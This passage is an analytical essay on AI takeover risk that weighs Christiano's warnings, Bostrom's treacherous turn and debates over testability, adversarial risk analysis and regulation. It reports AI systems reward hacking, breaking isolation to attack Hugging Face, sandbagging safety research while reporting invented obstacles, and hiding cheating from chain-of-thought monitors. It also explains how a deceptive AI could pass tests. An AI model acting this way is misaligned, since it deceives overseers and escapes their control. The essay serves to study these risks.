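A better argument for a high first factor starts from what training has done to existing AI systems. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, in which he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

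One of his lectures covers why an AI might try to take over, and another covers why it might succeed. In the first, he argues that training rewards AI systems for high scores and so produces systems that seek high scores, sometimes by cheating and lying. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he then argues that an AI comes to treat its restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles.

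Christiano's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking abilities. According to Fakti.bg, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but he says the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over. Those two missing elements would matter most for the first factor. The incident is strong evidence that agents will break rules together to get a good score, but much weaker evidence that they would want to rule anyone.

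Christiano says he has no quantitative model or set of similar cases from which to calculate a probability. He feels that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the odds of a takeover would be roughly even, and he hopes the real chance is much lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15 percent within three.

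Anyone who accepts even odds has to put both factors at 0.5 or more, and uncertainty about an AI's routes cannot support such a high figure for the first. Christiano does offer evidence about training, and he isn't a habitual pessimist. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But whether cheating on tests would lead to seizing power is still a matter of judgement.

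Researchers at Anthropic tested part of that step in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi et al., 2026). They trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, including ones that encouraged cheating. They report that the model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before this training. They think learning to cheat for reward is a plausible cause of the recent incidents and will become harder to prevent as models get smarter.

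The same experiment produced some of the best evidence against Christiano's conclusion. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), another essay by Alexander, explains that Hacker-Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the internet when someone urged it to. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. If cheating usually stays within graded tasks, training an AI to chase scores does not necessarily give it a general desire for power.

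Other experiments have had mixed results on how far bad behaviour spreads. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then recommended theft and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some people found this encouraging, because training in a few kinds of good behaviour might spread just as widely. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model which learned to cheat on real coding tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Three countermeasures worked, including more varied safety training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) reports cheating without such serious side effects.

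Alexander writes that the results from Hacker-Opus could be "incredibly great news" if they hold more widely. But software can score much of the work that companies want AI to do, such as writing code and running experiments, and an AI might treat that work as one long graded task. Qi and colleagues also warn that checking models for misalignment is getting very hard, so a model's good behaviour in ungraded tests is weaker evidence than it used to be of what it would do elsewhere.

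## The objection that the argument cannot be tested

If an AI with harmful goals would behave well until it could win, its good behaviour would look just like a safe AI's. Critics ask what evidence could reassure someone who reasons this way, and some conclude that the fear of AI is closer to religion than to science.

### Pointless suffering and well-behaved machines

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), John Danaher compares part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to an argument in the philosophy of religion. He was sympathetic to worries about AI and wanted to strengthen the case for them by finding its faults.

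The religious debate starts from suffering that seems pointless, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Nobody can think of a good that requires the deer's suffering, so there probably isn't one, which is evidence that such a God does not exist.

Sceptical theists reject the step from "we can see no purpose" to "there is probably no purpose". They say that people know of some goods and evils but have no reason to think these are representative of all the goods and evils that God would know about.

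Danaher finds the same pattern in the debate about AI. Critics of Bostrom propose keeping a new AI in a simulated environment, watching how it treats people in many situations, and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom responds with the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. Testers therefore cannot conclude that an AI is safe because it behaves well.

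Bostrom thought the deception could take many forms. An AI might fail difficult tests on purpose to avoid causing alarm. It might let its programmers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. Programmers could secretly monitor its internal workings, but a clever enough AI might guess this and disguise its thoughts. Bostrom thought it might be possible to catch an AI after it first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides that thought, but he warned that this period might be very short.

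### Absurdity or alarm

Sceptical theism seems to undermine ordinary moral judgements. Suppose someone walking in a wood finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost everyone would say that they should help. But a person who cannot tell whether suffering serves a greater good has no obvious grounds for thinking that helping is better than walking on. Critics use such cases to persuade theists to give up their scepticism.

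Danaher asks whether the treacherous turn has a similar drawback, and finds that it could lead to two opposite conclusions. One is that the idea is absurd. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then IBM's quiz-playing system Watson or Google's self-driving car might already be a superintelligence waiting for its chance. Danaher compares this to David Hume's argument that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume had a point, but people rightly ignore it when they make plans. On this reading, engineers should continue the cautious testing that has worked so far.

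The other possible conclusion is that Bostrom was not worried enough. People's sense of what is outlandish may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. If the treacherous turn is a serious possibility, people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned. They could not justify continuing by pointing to the benefits of AI, because something that helps them now might be part of a plan that harms them later. Danaher thinks scepticism may be more reasonable about an AI than about God. If God made everything, everything people observe is some evidence of what God intends, whereas testers see an AI only in a few artificial situations.

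Danaher does not choose between the two. He says that people in the debate need to settle how possible a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

Both readings treat good behaviour as if it were worthless as evidence, but the treacherous turn need not imply that. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI has harmful goals, and that a safe AI would certainly pass a test. If a harmful AI would pass 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of harmful goals to

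(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024.

If a harmful AI would pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the AI is harmful only to 19 percent. So testers need to know how likely a harmful AI would be to pass, and they can look for evidence about that. Nothing about Watson suggested that it could plan a deception, so the chance that it was a hidden superintelligence was negligible before anyone watched it play.

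More tests help catch a harmful AI only if it has a separate chance of failing each one. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12 percent chance of passing them all. But if it recognises every test, adding more doesn't make passing them all any harder.

### From goals to strategies

Danaher's paper is about inferring an AI's goals from its behaviour. People also infer that an AI has no way to win because they have found none, and this is even more like the inference in the dispute about suffering. Someone who can't see what good a deer's suffering serves and someone who can't see how an AI would win have both looked for something and not found it, perhaps because they know only a small part of what there is to find.

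But people can check how good they are at finding routes. The UK's AI Security Institute did so when it gave its Zero Energy network to AI models, which found ways in that its builders did not know about. Doubt about people's ability to find every route therefore has evidence behind it. Sceptical theism lacks such evidence, because nobody can check a list of moral goods against a being who knows them all. Doubt about routes also has clear limits, because known rules exclude some routes altogether.

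An AI can also shape the evidence about its goals more easily than the evidence about its routes. A flaw in a program is still there however well the AI behaves. But an AI that fails tests on purpose could make people underestimate the capability gap, and they might then trust their own search for routes too much.

### Poisoned cookies

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the most forceful recent version of the objection. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

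Barnett and colleagues are criticizing a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of what it wants, because its developers trained it to act friendly and many different goals could produce the same behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same could be said of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning theory is implausible. They say the same about AI, because millions of people use it every day, often in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

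The cookie example is persuasive because people already know that very few coworkers poison people. They have no similar experience with AIs much more capable than themselves. The office also did not train the coworker to hand out cookies. A closer comparison is a job applicant who is polite at an interview, knowing that the job depends on it. The interviewer learns less from this than from seeing the applicant be polite to a stranger on the train.

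Still, weak evidence of good intentions is not evidence of bad ones. Most polite applicants are not hiding anything serious, and Barnett and colleagues are right that "it could be pretending" is not a reason to think it is. Their example therefore weakens the strong conclusion much more than the modest one.

Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory of how training shapes AI make predictions about existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of evidence for "alien" drives, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all this behaviour is recognisably human.

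S.K., who annotated the essay online, answers that few humans share GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, since humans have committed genocide. Both sides interpret the behaviour after the fact. To learn anything from the next case of blackmail, they would have to say beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human.

In their essay, Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, and said only in hindsight that their theory had allowed for this all along. Treating takeover stories as lower bounds invites a similar complaint, because a critic can refute every story without refuting the conclusion.

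Barnett and colleagues also give a reason to expect AI's goals to be predictable. Evolution could shape human motives only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like a human upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. S.K. objects that people who grow up hearing that sex outside marriage is wrong often have it anyway. An upbringing may predict what people say they value better than what they do when tempted, and what an AI would do with a real chance of power is a question about behavior under temptation.

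### Learning by trial and error

People made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and improving the next version. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer in the same way. They point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their ideas only on AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues ask why the shift from weak AIs to dangerous ones should be so sharp. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which people can see problems and correct them.

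S.K. replies that no existing AI could take over or survive without people, so even one that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Its restraint is therefore little evidence of what a stronger one would do. S.K. adds that people can test each new version and still miss the problem. In AI 2027, a company builds several generations of AI and fails to notice that one whose reasoning it cannot read is misaligned. That story is fiction, so it shows how testing could fail but not how likely failure is.

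The argument about a single critical attempt still applies if AI becomes powerful gradually. Suppose a bank slowly increases the sums it trusts a cashier with, from £100 to £1 million. It will see the cashier handle many sums honestly, but these may all be too small to be worth losing a job over, so the bank still won't have seen what the cashier would do with enough money to run away and disappear.

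Gradual progress does provide more chances for a dishonest cashier, or a harmful AI, to make a mistake. Suppose each new AI has harmful goals and a 10 percent chance of misjudging its strength and making an attempt that people catch. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such attempt is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Over three generations, the chance of seeing at least one failed attempt is only 27 percent, but it rises with more generations. If harmful goals were common and progress gradual, people should therefore expect some failed attempts, and a long record without any would be evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a captive dragon, and say that how fast it grows hardly matters because it will roast its captors once it is fully grown. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about dragons. The calculation suggests that speed matters even if the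 dragon is hostile, since a slow-growing one has more time to reveal its hostility.

Critics of the strong conclusion are also making a forecast that nobody can test yet. S.K. says that rejecting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires assuming that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that developers can make it safe by testing weaker versions, or that alignment carries over easily from one system to the next. GPT-1 to GPT-5 could not have defeated humanity, so progress in controlling them does not show whether the same methods would work on an AI that could. Because both forecasts are untestable for now, neither side can win the argument on that objection alone, though one forecast may still be more likely than the other.

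The modest conclusion is easier to test than either forecast because it concerns how much people miss, and a more capable searcher can find what they missed.

### What AI does in tests and elsewhere

In 2015 Danaher could discuss only hypothetical deceptive AIs. Developers now publish evidence about how far they can trust their tests, and some of it is reassuring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

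How reassuring this is depends on whether Argon knew it was being tested. Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model notices tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. Google also could not rule out that Argon, without extra safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, and so might be able to evade human oversight.

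Zvi quotes reasoning in which Argon rejects a "compiler hijack" because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason depends on people finding out, so if Argon really acts on such reasons, it might behave differently when it expects nobody to notice. However, one line of reasoning is weak evidence about its motives.

Google's more worrying result came from a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage cheating was accidentally also applied to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers often monitor this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent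 more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the total amount of cheating also rose by 26 percent, every 100 cases at the start would become 126 by the end. Cases mentioned in the model's reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned cases would rise from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model who counted only the mentioned cases would conclude that cheating had fallen by a tenth.

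Google found that mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and was not part of any model Google released. But the result matches an earlier one in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), where penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. This weakens the hope that developers can make AI safe by fixing whatever they see, because some fixes remove only the visible signs. It is also the kind of early, repeatable finding that Barnett and colleagues ask for, although it concerns cheating and not a wish for power.

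According to Zvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. If an AI has to write out its reasoning to carry out a difficult plan, people have a good chance of catching it. That chance will shrink if later models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi describes a different problem, which OpenAI found with its model Astra. When researchers gave Astra work on AI safety, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks but described their purpose differently. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden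 marking criteria when told the work was for safety research, and about 16 percent when told it was for making AI more capable.

Marcus Williams, whom Zvi quotes, says there is no evidence that Astra did this strategically. A simpler explanation is that it treated the safety tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the problem.

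Whatever the cause, some people worried about AI had been looking for this kind of sabotage for years, while others thought the idea was silly. Suppose the worried group had given it a 30 percent chance of appearing by now and the sceptics 10 percent. Finding it would then triple the odds on the worried group's theory. But sceptics might also have expected an AI to make only a half-hearted effort at work it found suspicious, in which case the finding should change the odds much less.

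Tests can also make an AI look worse than it is outside them. Anthropic's researchers trained a model called Hacker-Opus to chase rewards. Someone who saw only its graded tests would have thought it far more dangerous in ordinary use than it seemed to be.

To judge how much to trust a test result, developers need to estimate how likely a harmful AI would be to pass. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) examines whether deception could have distorted Anthropic's assessment of a model. The evidence it considers includes how well the model can reason about being tested, whether its behaviour stays the same after release, and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. These trials are especially useful because the researchers know which flaw the model has, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

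Developers can also weaken a test by using it too often. Suppose every version of an AI has harmful goals, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of passing. If the developers make ten versions and release one that passes, there is a 65 percent chance that they will release a harmful AI, even though the test catches most versions. A new test that played no part in choosing the version to release would be more informative.

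### Observations that would count

Different parts of the argument need different tests, and many of them do not require waiting for a superintelligence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People miss routes that a more capable searcher would find | New AIs keep breaking into systems that experts and earlier AIs thought secure | Several generations of much more capable AIs find nothing that reviewers had missed |
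| Good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere | Models behave worse when they have good reason to think nobody is watching | Hidden checks after release keep finding the same behaviour as the tests |
| Training tends to produce goals that overpowering people would serve | Models gather money, access or copies of themselves when no task calls for it | Cheating for reward stays within graded tasks as models become more capable |
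| Skill in games and software carries over to conflicts in the world | AI beats well-equipped people in long contests with slow feedback | AI's advantage stays small in such contests while it grows in software |
| Lessons from weaker AIs will fail on stronger ones | Fixes that work on one generation often fail on the next | Researchers correctly predict each generation's failures before testing it |

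Zero Energy is evidence for the first claim, and Hacker-Opus is some evidence against the third. Both results are from 2026, so nobody knows whether they will last.

The table is useful only if people are willing to change their minds in both directions. If someone treats every reassuring result as the work of an AI clever enough to fake it, no result can count against their view, and Barnett and colleagues' complaint fully applies to them. A more careful sceptic would say how capable an AI must be to fake a particular result, and then accept that result from any AI that other evidence shows to be less capable.

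## Judging safety when the opponent cannot be modelled

People who protect ports and power grids from terrorists also have to judge safety against an opponent who plans. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. It multiplied three estimates:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this formula ignores how its three terms depend on one another. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the harm that a successful attack does. Strengthening one target lowers its vulnerability but also pushes attackers towards other targets, which raises the threat to them.

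### When the estimate changes the attack

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the third, so the two attacks the experts ranked most likely don't happen. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses this example to show that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can make a risk estimate wrong by responding to it.

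Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, both sides know that plan A has a 30 percent chance of working and plan B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. The attacker may be able to find out whether a plan would work before choosing. If he learns that both would, he picks A. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

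| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each plan would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes the attacker knows only what the defender knows will spend all the money on B. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means splitting the money.

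A long record of past attacks can also mislead. In a third example, 46 percent of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11 percent of type B, so the defender strengthens the targets of type A. But the attackers had sent nearly all their elite members on type A attacks. Elite members succeed 50 percent of the time with A and 91 percent with B, while ordinary members succeed 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. If the new defences push attackers towards B, those who switch will succeed about twice as often as before, whether they are elite or ordinary.

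Brown and Cox had criticised Ezell and other researchers for using the formula. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have.

Splitting the money protects against an attacker who knows more about plans A and B, but not against a plan C that the defender has never thought of. Brown and Cox also recommend resilience, which helps against both. A power grid that can cope with losing a substation will cope whether the cause is a bomb, a storm or something nobody imagined. But resilience depends on people being free to make repairs, and an AI that had overpowered them might stop them.

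### Modelling the opponent's choice

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed a framework for working out what an intelligent opponent will do. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), which applies it to people who attack their own organisation, presents it as a remedy for the faults of both game theory and conventional risk analysis. The defender

1. lists the actions open to the attacker;
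2. assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe;
3. has a computer generate thousands of possible attackers and find the best action for each;
4. treats the share of attackers who choose an action as its probability, and picks the defence with the best expected result.

If Ψ(d, a) is the benefit that the attacker expects from action a against defence d, the probability of that action is

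p(a | d) = P(no other action on the list has a higher Ψ).

Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues give a simple example in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*. An attacker strikes if he thinks his chance of success is above some break-even point. The defender doesn't know the break-even point but expects it to be about one third on average. She thinks the attacker would put his chance of success between 50 and 100 percent if she does nothing, and between 10 and 40 percent if she defends. In their simulation, the chance of attack is 92 percent without the defence and 43 percent with it.

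Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that this is more precise than asking experts directly how likely an attack is. In their comparison, direct estimates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points and simulated ones only about half a point. But each simulation used 10,000 random draws, and chance alone would make its result vary by

√((2/3 × 1/3) / 10,000) ≈ 0.005,

or half a point. So the comparison shows that the computer gives nearly the same answer every time it starts from the same assumptions, which could still be wrong.

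Adversarial risk analysis fails when the attacker has an option that the analyst didn't list. The probabilities of the listed actions add up to 1, so any other action is given a probability of zero. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, allow for uncertainty about how events will turn out, the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources, and how the opponent makes decisions. But the analyst still has to determine what the attacker could do before running any simulation.

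An analyst can add "something else" to the list of possible attacks. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the attacker has an unlisted option he prefers to all the others. The probability of every listed attack then falls by 30 percent, but she cannot use the model to work out which defence would stop the unlisted one. She also has to estimate the 30 percent from outside the model, based on how well people have searched for other options. A failed search is weak evidence that there are none if the opponent is much better at searching.

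Simulating a more capable opponent's reasoning is also hard. Banks and colleagues describe levels of strategic thinking, in which a level-1 thinker assumes the opponent doesn't plan, a level-2 thinker assumes the opponent is at level 1, and so on. They report that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess. An AI might go further. Even if it didn't, analysts could anticipate only the moves they could find themselves. Adversarial risk analysis is therefore most useful against people, and against AIs that plan no better than the analysts.

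### Unable or unwilling

Regulators can ask a developer to show that its system won't cause a disaster, instead of asking critics to show how it could. The developer can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides a claim such as "this reactor is safe to run" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

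Writing a safety case doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks hard about the dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the team behind its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had missed the danger.

A developer can argue that an AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, even without a complete list of routes to one, if every route needs some ability that the AI lacks. For example, an AI that loses track of any task after an hour can't carry out a plot that takes months. Tests have to show that the AI lacks the ability and isn't failing on purpose.

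This kind of argument stops working as AI improves. Anthropic had concluded that its earlier models could not give significant help to people with basic technical knowledge who wanted to make biological or chemical weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, and added stronger protections as a precaution. The change can also be abrupt. A later OpenAI model broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network on every attempt, after an earlier one had always failed.

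A developer can argue instead that an AI does not want to cause a catastrophe. If this is true, the argument covers every route to catastrophe, including those nobody has foreseen. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei treats the key question as whether AIs would choose to take over.

The evidence about an AI's goals has to become much stronger as the argument from inability weakens. Suppose a developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If the AI has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the developer need only show that the chance of its trying is below 1 in 10. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 29 trials without an attempt would be enough, because

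0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

If the AI would certainly succeed, the chance that it tries must itself be below 1 in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 trials without an attempt, assuming the trials are independent and resemble the real opportunity. An AI that had decided to wait for a real opportunity would pass all 30,000, and nobody can safely give it one as a test.

Looking inside the AI might provide better evidence, but Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that his company still understands only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside its models. Developers will therefore increasingly need arguments about an AI's goals, even though these are the arguments they are least able to support.

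### What developers and regulators cannot exclude

Developers do not claim to have ruled out every danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't. Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Companies list many unlikely events in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry is weak evidence of how probable Anthropic thinks extinction is.

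The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a safety margin to cover abilities that developers' tests failed to reveal and improvements made after an assessment. Engineers also leave a margin when they build a bridge to carry twice the expected load, but they know roughly how much loads vary. Nobody knows how large a margin would cover the ways an AI could cause harm that people have not thought of.

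Another answer is to define a danger by its result. Tom's Hardware describes a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Washington, under which the government could block a model that risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a developer's loss of control over its AI. "Loss of control" covers any route to that outcome, so lawmakers don't have to predict the AI's strategy. But the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge, who might not be persuaded if officials believed a dangerous route existed but couldn't describe it.

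When people cannot predict how a model would outwit them, their ignorance favours release if the government must prove that the model is dangerous, and delay if the developer must prove that it is safe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal of the second kind, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

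Approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Zvi supports independent audits of developers' risk reports, but doesn't know how to specify a report that would be hard for a company to game.

### Why forecasters disagree about unknown routes

Forecasters who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe have to decide how much of that probability to assign to routes nobody has described. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent.

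Long discussions barely changed either figure, although both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an evaluation showing that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

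Different views of unknown routes could explain part of this. Suppose two forecasters agree that the routes people have described add up to a 0.1 percent risk. One adds almost nothing for undescribed routes, reasoning that extinction is very rare and people usually adapt. The other adds 20 percentage points, reasoning that a superintelligence would probably find a route. Their estimates would differ by a factor of about 200 even if they agreed about every pandemic and cyberattack scenario. The institute found that the groups disagreed mainly about the long term and about how the world works.

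The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a probability of 30 percent and the worried group gave 40 percent. Many of the sceptics, then, were not confident that people would stay safe from AI for ever, but they expected any disaster to take longer.

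Forecasting records have not yet shown whose estimates of AI risk to believe. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts about 9 percent. AI reached it that July. But people who had done better on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk.

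Forecasters' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are better evidence of what forecasters believe than of how likely a catastrophe is. A forecaster can make an estimate more useful by stating how much of it comes from ways a catastrophe could happen that the forecaster has not described. Others then know which part of the estimate to change when a scenario is refuted.

### Limiting how fast the gap grows

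If people can't list the routes an AI might take or be sure of its goals, they can still try to control how much more capable than them it becomes. Amodei's November essay proposes that developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the wait might last 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod that stops a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work.

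A fixed wait acts like a control rod because it slows development proportionally more when development is faster. If a model would otherwise take 180 days to help build its successor, a 75-day wait makes the cycle about 40 percent longer. The same wait makes a 10-day cycle 8.5 times as long.

However, a waiting period doesn't limit how large each improvement is. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let a government body require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. Smaller steps would help because, when an AI is only slightly better than the last, people searching for flaws are more likely to find the ones it could find. Experience with the previous model would also be a better guide to the next.

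A limit on AI capability requires a way to measure it, and there is no equivalent of chess's Elo rating for acting in the world. Regulators could instead limit computing power, which is easier to measure. But if they let it double each year while better methods tripled what developers got from each unit of it, effective computing power would still grow sixfold a year.

Neither proposal stops the gap from growing. In his September essay, quoted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), Amodei argued that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on researchers using the time well, and on present models being similar enough to later ones for what they learn to still apply.

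Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that their definition of superintelligence includes any system able to dominate humans. If governments could enforce it, a ban would protect against unforeseen ways an AI could cause harm more thoroughly than a delay would. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he expects great benefits from AI.

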